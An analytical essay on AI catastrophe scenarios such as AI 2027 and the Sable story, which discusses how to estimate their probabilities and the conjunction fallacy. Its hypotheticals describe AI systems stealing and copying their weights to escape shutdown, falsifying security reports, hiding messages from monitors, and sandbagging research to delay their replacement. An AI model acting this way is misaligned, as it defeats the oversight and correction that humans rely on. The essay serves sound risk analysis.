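# Single AI Catastrophe Stories and the Argument That Catastrophe Has Many Routes

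## One story, many routes: the objection and the probability behind it

People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence often make their case with a story. It begins in something like the present and follows an AI system and the people around it through a series of events that leaves humanity dead or permanently out of power. Critics usually respond by picking out an event they find hard to believe. If the AI could not have stolen a copy of itself, or if governments would have noticed, the disaster does not happen and the danger looks small. The standard reply is that the story was only one route to catastrophe and that others would have led there too.

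A second, opposite complaint is that such stories can be too convincing. Every event in a well-made story sounds reasonable, so a reader who accepts each one can finish far more convinced of the disaster than the steps justify. This reader has misjudged the story itself, by not noticing how quickly the probability of the whole sequence falls as likely steps are added. The critic who makes the first complaint may correctly judge the story unlikely but then wrongly apply that judgement to its ending. Some elementary probability theory shows the difference between the two mistakes.

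### The stories in dispute

Two stories from 2025 have drawn most of the discussion. One is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published online that April. In it, an American company hands its AI research over to AI systems during 2027, then finds signs that those systems have goals of their own. A Chinese rival is a few months behind, and the company must decide whether to slow down. In one ending it keeps racing, and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other it slows down, and its systems turn out to share their makers' aims.

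The other story fills Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it, an AI named Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), runs a copy that nobody monitors, starts a pandemic, and then improves itself into a superintelligence that no human can resist.

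*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus's 2025 review of the book, objected to several of these events: Sable's makers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI through years of plague. Kraus thought this unrealistic today and "seriously implausible" in a world that had already built Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares addressed this kind of complaint in *One Extinction Scenario*, a page of the book's online resources. They wrote that Part II is not a prediction and that any particular path becomes very unlikely after only a few plausible-looking choices. They held that the ending can still be easier to foresee than the path, "because many paths lead to the same destination."

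The argument over *AI 2027* went much the same way, but with numbers. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described the plot as a pile of longshots and warned that the whole thing fails if any one of them does. He supposed that there were eight, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and multiplied to get about 4 in 100 billion. That figure is for the scenario unfolding as written, but Marcus also applied it to the ending, calling the chance of that ending within a decade "indistinguishable from zero". In that peculiar ending, domesticated human-like creatures have replaced humanity, so his claim may well be literally true. But a reader could easily mistake it for an estimate of the chance that humans lose control to AI.

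Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, gave the defender's reply in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). He conceded that the particular goals the AIs acquire in the story had, as he remembered it, perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, and that any other specific guess would also have been unlikely. But he thought the ending was overdetermined once everyone defers to AI systems whose aims conflict with human ones, meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. The bioweapon in the story was just the mechanism the authors had picked.

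Marcus also raised the opposite worry. People love concrete, vivid scenarios, he noted, and are not good at estimating probabilities from them.

### Outcomes, routes and two forms of argument

The *outcome* is the end state whose probability is in question, such as humans permanently losing control to AI systems. A *route* is a sequence of events that leads to the outcome. A *single-path story* is a concrete narrative of one route from start to finish.

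People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is often have different outcomes in mind. Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans at under 50%, since keeping them alive would take few of its resources. But he placed the scenario's point of no return at the end of 2027, more than two years before anyone dies. His probability of extinction should therefore differ from his probability of loss of control.

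A catastrophe story can also get its timing wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario has therefore already missed its specific dates and numbers, but a prediction of the same outcome with no date could still come true.

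A *conjunctive argument* is one in which several conditions must all hold for the conclusion to follow. In a *disjunctive argument*, any one of several conditions is enough. According to the EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a disaster that needs all of its conditions is no more probable than the least likely of them, and a disaster that needs only one is at least as probable as the most likely. The entry lists the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who made catastrophe depend on six conditions, as an example of the conjunctive approach and Soares as an example of the disjunctive one.

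A single-path story is conjunctive, because it comes true only if everything in it happens. Its defenders reply that catastrophe is disjunctive, because any one of several routes would be enough. The essayist Gwern argues more generally in *Technology Forecasting* that critics of a technology tend to treat every step of one design as necessary, when the technology succeeds if any design works and fails only if they all do. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing bomb material in parallel, each with formidable obstacles, and needed only one to work. The example applies less well to catastrophes, because the engineers in such projects want the result and look for another way whenever one fails. There may be nobody looking for another way to cause a disaster unless the AI itself is, and whether it would be is disputed.

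### The probability of a story

The chain rule gives the probability that every step of a route happens. For three steps it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

P(A) is the probability of the first step. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(B|A) is the probability of the second step, counting only futures in which the first has happened. This is called a *conditional probability*. P(C|A and B) is the probability of the third step given that the first two have happened.

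Suppose A is that a company builds an AI more capable than its own researchers, B is that this AI has goals its makers did not intend, and C is that it then escapes their control. Someone who puts A at 50%, B at 40% given A, and C at 50% given both should put the probability of all three at 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. One mistake is to multiply the stand-alone probabilities of the steps instead. B cannot happen without A, so its stand-alone probability is 20%, and C cannot happen without A and B, so its stand-alone probability is 10%. Multiplying 50%, 20% and 10% gives 1%, which is ten times too low because it counts the uncertainty of the first step three times and that of the second twice. This mistake is part of what Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy, the practice of making an event look improbable by listing many stages and multiplying estimates that are too low.

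Marcus assumed, for simplicity, that his eight longshots were statistically independent, meaning that one happening would not make any other more likely. If the first keeps his 5% probability but each of the other seven has a 50% chance given those before it, the probability of all eight is still low, but it rises ten-million-fold, from 4 in 100 billion to about 4 in 10,000.

Even with proper conditional estimates, a long story can be improbable. If a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance given all the steps before it, the chance that it has held so far is 81% after two steps, 59% after five, and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, after all ten. The story will probably not happen, even though each step is likely. A reader who is 90% sure of it has mistaken the probability of a single step for the probability of the whole story.

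The product also can't exceed its smallest factor, because no factor can exceed 1. If the AIs' goals in *AI 2027* had a 20% chance of being right, the full story had at most a 20% chance, however likely the rest of it was. Someone could accept that cap and still assign a much higher probability to loss of control, because other goals could have led there too.

### From the story to the outcome

Write S for a story and O for its outcome. Every future in which the story comes true contains the outcome, and the outcome may also turn up in other futures. Hence:

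P(O) = P(S) + P(O without S)

The second term cannot be negative, so a story can be no more probable than its outcome. The same goes for every other route, including the likeliest, and this puts a floor under the outcome. There is a ceiling as well. Given a complete list of routes R₁ to Rₙ, every future that contains the outcome belongs to at least one of them, and adding up their probabilities counts each such future at least once. Putting the two together:

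largest P(Rᵢ) ≤ P(O) ≤ P(R₁) + P(R₂) + … + P(Rₙ)

The probability of catastrophe equals its upper bound, the sum of the routes' probabilities, only when no two routes can happen together. If two can, the sum counts some futures more than once and is too high. An incomplete list of routes still gives a lower bound, but not an upper bound, because the missing routes could add any amount.

A detailed story tends to set a very low floor on the probability of catastrophe, because even the most likely of a vast number of stories can be very unlikely. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) that a narrative in which humans lose control at the end of 2027 was more likely than any other particular story. But he expected the real course of events to include wars, scandals or strange legislation that no such narrative contains, and he put the median date around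 2030 or 2031.

A story with a probability of 1% leaves open the second term of the equation, the probability of catastrophe by other routes. Someone who thinks that AI systems will mostly do as their makers intend, and that only a few odd accidents could end in disaster, might put the other routes at 1%, for a total of 2%. Someone who thinks that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and that most courses of events therefore end in catastrophe, might put them at 59%, for a total of 60%. These two people can agree about every part of the story and still disagree about the futures it leaves out, so going through its plot step by step will not reveal their disagreement.

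Ruling out the story therefore achieves little by itself. If both people learn only that this exact sequence will not occur, the first person's estimate drops from 2% to about 1%, and the second's from 60% to 59.6%. The first drop is large in relative terms because half of the risk, as that person saw it, ran through this one story.

However, "learn nothing else" is a strong condition that a good objection seldom meets. Kraus doubted Sable's luck, but he also made the broader complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes assume society will sleepwalk into superintelligence, without the public alarm, regulation and gradual safety work that might come first. If he is right, many other routes become less likely too, so replying that Sable's route was only one of many does not answer him.

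### Mixed forms

Real models of risk are rarely all "and" or all "or". The EA Forum entry calls both pure forms simplifications and gives a mixed case, in which a disaster happens if (C1 and C2) or C3. If C1 has a probability of 50% and C2 has a probability of 40% given C1, the probability of both is 20%. If C3 has a probability of 10%, the bounds put the probability of disaster between 20% and 30%. If C3 is also independent of the pair, the exact figure is 20% + 10% − 2%, or 28%, where the subtraction avoids double-counting the futures in which both routes happen. If a critic shows that C2 is impossible, that rules out the first route and lowers the total to the 10% risk from C3.

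The essay *AI doom is not only disjunctive* applies the same structure to AI development. It treats the risk from any single project to build human-level AI as conjunctive and fairly low, and the risk from all such projects over time as disjunctive and therefore higher. Twenty projects with a 2% chance of disaster each would carry a combined risk of about 33% if they were independent. But if all twenty used the same methods, and those methods were either sound or unsound for everyone, the combined risk could be close to 2%. The combined risk can be anywhere from 2% to 40%, depending on how far the projects share causes of failure.

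Some conditions apply to every route, as C0 does in C0 and ((C1 and C2) or C3). If C0 fails, every route fails. Gwern accepts conjunctive reasoning in such cases, where a law of physics rules out the goal or every known method requires the same difficult step. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains such a condition, since somebody has to build the superintelligence first. One reviewer counted the chance that nobody builds it as a reason for optimism. Harms, defending the book, insisted on separating the question of how likely disaster is if someone builds a superintelligence from the question of whether anyone will. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of disaster from superintelligence, so a low figure could reflect confidence in the technology or only the hope that governments will ban it.

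## Why added detail makes a story more convincing and less probable

Writers who want readers to believe in an AI catastrophe usually describe how it happened. Readers wonder how the AI got out of the company's computers and why nobody stopped it, so the writer adds events to explain both. By the chain rule of probability, each added event lowers the probability of the full sequence or at best leaves it unchanged, but readers often judge the sequence to be more probable. Psychologists call this the *conjunction fallacy*, the error of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

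### Forecasts with and without a cause

The experiments closest to AI scenarios come from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, who asked people in 1982 to forecast events of the following year. Half of a group of 245 Canadian undergraduates estimated the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. Any flood of the second kind is also a flood of the first kind. But the average estimate was 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for a flood from a Californian earthquake. (These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

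Experts made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, answered similar questions. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. A second group gave 0.47% to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. On average, participants rated a 30% fall in American oil consumption 0.22% likely on its own and 0.36% likely when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this gap was smaller because a large fall in oil use already makes people think of high prices.

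In each pair, the added event could cause the other, and this causal link seems to matter. In another experiment, students considered Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey of adult men. Of these students, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. Only 29% made the same error when the question paired Mr. F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr. G., although each fact was as likely as before.

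Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was again under police investigation, and they ranked the possible findings by likelihood. Among students whose list said only that he had killed an employee, 23% thought this more likely than that he was a drug addict. Among those whose list said he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. The second statement covers fewer cases because it excludes revenge and self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind unprompted. Catastrophe stories supply many such motives, since few readers have considered why an AI might want to steal its own weights.

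### Why the extra event persuades

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to occur. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion of Poland. That high conditional probability raises the forecaster's estimate that both will happen, and the forecaster makes too little allowance for how unlikely the invasion is.

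A related error appears with longer sequences. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between gambles on a single event and on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of a compound event to be too close to that of its components, so they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. A reader of the earlier ten-step story who starts from the 90% chance of a single step and adjusts too little will still think the whole story likely, though its chance is about 35%.

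Imagining an event may be enough to make it seem more likely, even if people don't explain how it could happen. Earlier studies had attributed the effect of explaining a hypothetical event to the causal connections people form as they explain it, but Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, proposed that the event might simply have become easier to imagine. The first of Carroll's two experiments involved 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning, although neither group had learned anything new about the campaign. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* similarly reports that mock jurors gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people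 whose DNA would match.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but were "highly misleading" as the main way of assessing probabilities. They quoted a character in *The Mikado* to explain that an analyst's plausible additions lend "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative". In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the story of Sable, used the Polish result to ask readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

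### Did people misunderstand the question?

The best-known conjunction problem concerns Linda, a bright and outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. One reply is that they read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case they made no error.

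Tversky and Kahneman tested this by having a new group rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives people less reason to read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist." Even so, 82% rated feminist bank teller higher. When the simpler statement described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, the figure dropped to 57%. So misreading may account for some of the errors, though probably not most of them. It also cannot explain the forecasts about Poland because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, each group saw only one statement. The people estimating the chance of a suspension of relations were not shown the statement that mentioned an invasion, so they had no reason to read their own as ruling one out.

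In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) criticized the Linda problem's use of the word "probability", which in ordinary speech can mean that something is plausible or makes a credible story. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule, and then asked the students to paraphrase the word for someone who did not know it. Only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase.

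If they are right, many of these students were sensibly answering a different question. This should still worry anyone who collects opinions about AI scenarios, because a reader who calls a story probable may mean only that it is coherent. The defence also does not cover every case. The forecasters chose percentages, and in another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 125 students could win real money by picking a sequence of die rolls. 65% picked a sequence that contained a shorter one on offer, so their choice could win only if the shorter one won too.

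Wording makes a large difference. When students estimated what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When students instead estimated how many of 100 men belonged to each group, 25% did. This fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting individuals makes it easier to see that one group contains the other, whereas Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that it removes the ambiguity of "probability". Under either explanation, a reader of a catastrophe story might judge it better by imagining 100 futures and counting how many are left after each event.

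The two camps later ran joint tests with an arbiter, reported in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They disagreed about whether frequency wording removes the effect altogether, and whether some people take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work with 1,032 people. It found the effect again for Linda but not for a second character, James, and it found no support for the ambiguity explanation.

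The Linda result has also held up in a much larger sample. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a version in which separate groups rated the two statements on a six-point scale. Bank teller averaged 2.43 and feminist bank teller 3.38, and a second wave gave nearly the same figures. The failure with James fits a caution in the 1983 paper. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the results do not measure how common such errors are. When they removed the description and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

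### Evidence from stories about AI and other risks

Nobody appears to have repeated the Polish experiment with an AI catastrophe, giving one group only the ending and another the ending with its causes. Some recent studies are similar, and their results are mixed.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, of whom 87 continued past a short reading. The reading was one of four texts, assigned at random. One was an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid near-future scenario, and another was a news article that avoided the subject of extinction. No text significantly changed how far the experts agreed with statements about AI risk, but with only about 20 readers per text, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

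Other researchers have measured feelings about a risk, which can change while its estimated probability stays the same. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people read a short story about an AI harm such as deepfakes or chemical weapons. Stories about an individual victim raised concern more than versions with statistics did. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write about their own lives after cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites, with an AI suggesting how to continue. The risk felt closer to them than to people who read an expert-written story on the same issue.

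Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that detail can make a story less convincing. Their science-funding story included a 14-month wait for a medical specialist. The wait was the second most common theme both in what participants said worked and in what they said did not. Some could picture it, but others did not believe it, which was also Kraus's reaction to Sable.

Two experiments asked about likelihood, and neither clearly showed that a frightening story makes the frightening outcome seem more probable. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), people who read personalised letters about climate change lowered their estimates of how likely a good future was, but barely changed their estimates for the bad one. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a test with 42 people, about half of whom first imagined being an American president facing a Chinese AI breakthrough.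 That group's estimates of cooperation between the two countries may have gone up, but the sample is too small to support much.

### A short story, one detail at a time

In this example with invented numbers, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that humans permanently lose control to AI systems by 2050. A writer turns this ending into a story by adding four details.

| Story so far | Probability of the story | Probability of the outcome |
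|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control to AI systems | 10% | 10% |
| Before that, the leading AI company let its AI run its computer network | 9% | 10% |
| The AI used this access to copy itself to outside servers | 6% | 10% |
| The AI also wrote the security reports, and recorded the copying as a routine backup | 3% | 10% |
| Marta, the engineer on duty, was listening to opera | 0.01% | 10% |

The second row shows how the error arises. A reader might think there is a 60% chance that the company gives its AI this access, a 15% chance of losing control if it does, and a 2.5% chance if it does not. The story with access then has a probability of 9% (60% times 15%). The futures without access add another 1%, which brings the total chance of losing control back to 10%. But a reader who has just imagined the AI running the network will probably think of the 15%, and so judge the longer story more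 probable than the ending alone. Of the futures that fit the story so far, the next detail holds in two thirds, the one after that in half of those, and the last in one in 300 of what remains.

The falling percentages do not show how the first three details differ from the opera. A detail is *evidential* if learning that it is true would change a reasonable estimate of how likely the outcome is, usually because the detail bears on how the outcome could happen. Otherwise it is *decorative*. If the reader learned that the company had given its AI control of the network, the chance of losing control would rise from 10% to 15%, but learning about Marta's taste in music would not change it.

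The writer made the story up, so it is not evidence that any of this has happened. An evidential detail gives the reader something to check, and only the result of that check should count as evidence. A decorative detail gives the reader nothing worth checking, but it may make the story more persuasive by making the scene easier to picture.

Evidence can also strongly support a detailed story and still leave it improbable. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji showed that evidence may justify two claims together more than it justifies one of them, and *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks* applies his analysis to the conjunction fallacy. Suppose that, before anyone describes Linda, there is a 1% chance that she is a bank teller and a 0.1% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. The description might halve the first probability to 0.5% and triple the second to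 0.3%, but she would still be more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller. Similarly, the discovery that an AI had falsified security reports could make the fourth version of the story several times more likely without making it more likely than its ending alone.

### What the bias leaves open

The outcome's probability is 10% in every row of the table. A reader who thought the fourth version of the story was 30% likely should lower that estimate to 3%. If they had inferred from it that the outcome was at least 30% likely, they would lose that reason for worry and have to rely on their other evidence, which might support 10%, or much more or less. Learning that the story was too persuasive is not evidence for any of these figures.

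The Istanbul forecasts leave a similar question open. If an invasion together with a suspension of relations had a 0.47% chance, then a suspension had at least that chance, and the 0.14% average was too low. Perhaps the forecasters who estimated only the suspension had not thought of an invasion of Poland. A story can also show readers a route they had overlooked, and raising their estimate of the outcome then corrects an earlier mistake. Researchers study this effect directly in experiments on unpacking, where they divide a general event into named cases.

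Bar-Hillel also found that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several independent events will occur, guessing too close to the chance of a single event. For example, seven independent dangers with a 10% chance each give a 52% chance that at least one occurs. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge by scenarios favour an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. If AI catastrophe is more like the failure of a careful plan, a reader could overestimate the story's probability while underestimating that of catastrophe.

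## What follows when one step in a story is implausible

Showing that one event in a catastrophe story is impossible refutes the story, but the probability of the catastrophe itself may fall a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether other routes to it need the same event. If Sable could not have stolen its own weights, a bribed engineer might have carried them out of the building, and the rest of the plot might go ahead much as before. But if nobody can build an AI as capable as Sable, both versions of the story fail.

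### Shared and replaceable steps

A *shared step* is one that every route to the outcome must include. A *replaceable step* is one that could be swapped for another event without changing the outcome. In the example above, building the AI is a shared step and stealing the weights is a replaceable one.

Whether the routes to a catastrophe share a step depends on the outcome. Every or nearly every route to humans permanently losing control to AI systems needs an AI whose aims conflict with human ones. That step is replaceable if the outcome is millions of deaths in which AI played some part, since terrorists could cause those deaths using an AI that did exactly what they asked.

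Many steps fall in between, because most routes pass through them but a few do not. Safety engineers have a similar problem with fault trees, diagrams of how separate failures combine to cause an accident. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, suggest that the importance of a failure should depend on where it sits in the tree as well as on how probable it is. A pump with no backup matters more than an equally unreliable pump with three backups. Likewise, a critic of a story can be right that an event is improbable, but the event may matter little.

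### The substitution test

A reader can find out how much an event matters by removing it from the story, asking what else could have the same effect, and estimating the probability that something does. It helps to describe the effect without mentioning the event. For example, stealing the weights gives Sable a copy of itself that nobody monitors, so the reader should ask how else an AI might come to run unmonitored.

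*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, gives an AI several ways to escape being shut down. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company shuts down Agent-4, an AI researcher that has turned against the company. In the follow-up, Agent-4 expects this and plans to escape. Copying its own weights to outside servers would leave it with little computing power and no excuse if anyone noticed, so it lets Chinese hackers steal them instead. Later it also copies itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms, and finally it leaks its weights to public websites. Ruling out any one of these routes would leave the others. But a writer can always invent another, which takes much less work than estimating whether it would succeed.

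Suppose that humans permanently lose control only if four steps happen in order. The probabilities in parentheses are illustrative, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. First, the AI is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend (0.4). Second, it gains the resources it needs (0.7 by any method, including 0.2 by the method named in the story). Third, it avoids correction (0.5). Fourth, its position becomes irreversible (0.5). For simplicity, the last two probabilities do not depend on how the AI gained its resources.

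Named story: 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02

Outcome: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.07

Suppose a critic proves that the named method cannot work. An AI that would have used it may turn to another method. If it succeeds half the time, the probability for the other methods rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the outcome falls only from 7% to 6%. A different critic does not dispute the method but shows that misalignment is half as likely as the reader thought.

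| | Named story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 2% | 7% |
| The named method is impossible | 0% | 6% |
| Misalignment is half as likely | 1% | 3.5% |

The critic who only halved the story's probability lowered the estimated risk by three and a half percentage points, compared with one point for the critic who refuted the story entirely.

In general, if *r* is the probability that something else would have the same effect as the missing event, ruling out the event lowers the probability of the outcome by P(story) × (1 − *r*). In the example, that probability would fall from 7% to 5% if no substitute were possible, and would stay at 7% if a substitute were certain. So an objection that affects only the named method can remove at most the 2 percentage points that the story contributed.

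### The reason behind the objection

A critic's reason for doubting one event may also count against its substitutes, as with Kraus's complaint about sleepwalking into superintelligence. One person might doubt that Sable could steal its weights because the file is too large to send out unnoticed. That objection doesn't apply to an AI that stays in the company's data centre and works from there, as Agent-4 does in most of *AI 2027*. Another person might doubt the theft because companies will watch such a capable AI closely enough to catch any serious misbehaviour. If so, the AI will also have trouble avoiding correction in the data centre, which is a step both routes require.

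In *AI 2027*, the company's AIs begin in March 2027 to reason in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people cannot read, instead of written English. *AI 2027* acknowledges that this might not happen and lists other developments that would be "functionally similar for our story". Companies might train AIs to think in efficient artificial languages. Or they might train the English reasoning to look nice, and the AIs might learn to pass each other messages that seem harmless to a monitor. But *AI 2027* adds that if the AIs still reasoned in mostly faithful English when they took over AI research, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The argument therefore depends on humans being unable to follow the AIs' reasoning, and neuralese is only one way that could happen. A critic would do better to challenge that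 condition than to argue about neuralese.

Other objections apply only to a stronger claim than the story needs. According to its writers, the plot of *AI 2027* doesn't require an AI that could talk anyone into anything, which many readers doubt is possible. They say the plot would still make sense if Agent-5, the AI that wins over the American government, were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

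### When "other routes" is a poor reply

Pointing to other routes is a fair answer to someone who thinks that refuting one story rules out its outcome, but it is less convincing when the writer chose that story because it seemed the most plausible. The race ending of *AI 2027*, in which the AIs take over, was chosen this way. A writer who considers ten routes and publishes the one that looks strongest must have found the other nine weaker. If the published route fails because of something the writer missed, the writer may have missed similar problems in the other nine.

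Another invented example shows how much this could matter. A reader gives equal weight to a pessimistic view, on which catastrophe has a 10% chance, and an optimistic view, on which it has a 1% chance, and so puts catastrophe at 5.5%. The best story a careful writer can find has an 80% chance of surviving expert criticism if the pessimistic view is right, because workable routes are then common, and a 20% chance if the optimistic view is right. Then experts refute the story. The optimistic view is now four times as likely as the pessimistic one, and the reader's estimate drops to 2.8%. If the writer offers a new story of the same quality and experts refute that one independently, the estimate drops to about 1.5%. The two refutations give the reader good reason to think a third route less likely too, even though the experts haven't examined it.

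The drop should be smaller if the writer did not choose the strongest route. Writers also want readers to believe them, so they may choose a route that is easy to explain over a more likely one that is not. Gatlen, who wrote a long response to *AI 2027* on an online forum, thought that Agent-5 could probably take over much faster than it does in the story, but that trying to predict its moves would be futile and would make the scenario sound needlessly like science fiction. If nobody can describe the strongest routes, refuting one that can be described is weaker evidence against them. But critics cannot examine those routes either, so the defender needs some other reason to believe in them. One such reason, if true, would be that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it.

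If a defender replaces every refuted step with another and never lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe, the claim becomes untestable, because no discovery about any step could count against it. A defender can avoid this by saying in advance which discoveries would be good news. The scenario's writers did this when they said it would be good news if AIs reasoned in English that faithfully reflected their thinking.

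Later events can also show whether a step is plausible. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. This supports the step in which an AI gains unauthorised access, but not a whole route to catastrophe, because the models kept to their assigned exercises and did not try to hide what they did.

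### Would Agent-4 build Agent-5?

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 wants its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. One objection, based on the scenario's own assumptions, is that Agent-4 must then solve an alignment problem like the one its makers failed to solve. In the story, it succeeds within about a month, using 300,000 copies of itself that work at 60 times human speed. It avoids most of the difficulty by giving Agent-5 one simple aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

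Gatlen thought this was too fast. Gatlen intuitively estimated a 7.4% chance that a month would be enough to align Agent-5 sufficiently, and a 21.3% chance that Agent-4 would believe it had done so. If Agent-4 did not believe this, Gatlen estimated a 58.2% chance that it would delay its replacement by three months or more, through sabotage or by secretly doing worse research than it could. These figures imply a chance of about 46% (0.787 × 0.582) that Agent-4's doubts cause such a delay. The story already includes a milder version of this, in which Agent-4 holds back on research that would lead to its replacement by an AI it does not control.

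Agent-5 matters to the story because it is too capable for humans to contain. If Agent-4 refuses to build it, humans could still fail to contain AI in several other ways. Agent-4 could run more copies of itself or design better chips, neither of which requires it to trust a new mind. The company could have the successor built by a different AI that doesn't care about preserving its own goals. Or Agent-4 could escape. *AI 2027* calls escape unlikely because the risk of discovery would outweigh the benefits, but the first reason it gives for doubting this is that aligning a successor might be difficult. If Gatlen is right about that difficulty, escape becomes more tempting.

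Agent-4's creation of Agent-5 therefore looks replaceable, and Gatlen expected pressure from rivals to eventually force Agent-4 to go ahead. But the delay could still affect the outcome. In the story, the company's researchers circulate their warning about Agent-4 in September 2027, and humans have their last plausible chance to keep control in December. Another three months would roughly double the time for correcting Agent-4, and avoiding correction is a step the routes share. Gatlen thought a delay might lead to better outcomes for this kind of reason. The delay might also do little good, because the Chinese rival is only two months behind when the warning appears, and its AI is misaligned too.

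Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, had already made the objection in a more general form. In one example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new AI starts taking apart the hardware that its maker runs on. Salib argued that an AI's behaviour would depend on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. An AI with only the first two has good reason to delay improving itself. Salib thought that safe orders were much more likely than dangerous ones, and that AIs could cooperate well enough to avoid an arms race among themselves. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* draws the stronger conclusion that a misaligned AI cannot rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence unless it can also solve alignment.

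In this form, the objection applies to every route on which an AI chooses to make itself much more capable, which includes Sable's as well as Agent-4's, but not to every route to losing control. Salib pointed out that humans might build a dangerous superintelligence without help from AI, and that weaker AIs could still do harm on the scale of a nuclear war. Salib concluded that estimates of the risk should come down but that careful regulation was still worthwhile.

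Others doubt that an AI would hold back from improving itself. *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* (FOOM is slang for explosive self-improvement) argues that an AI could run experiments on copies of itself and might accept some change in its goals in return for much more power. An AI may also have little choice, since companies already use their models to help build the next ones.

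The objection works only if alignment is hard, and if it is hard for Agent-4, it is probably hard for humans too. Suppose the named method in the illustrative example is an AI building its own successor. Ruling this out lowers the probability of the outcome from 7% to 6%. But if the same argument persuades a reader to raise the probability of misalignment from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability of the outcome rises to 9%. A successful objection could therefore raise a reader's overall estimate, unless they already thought alignment was that hard.

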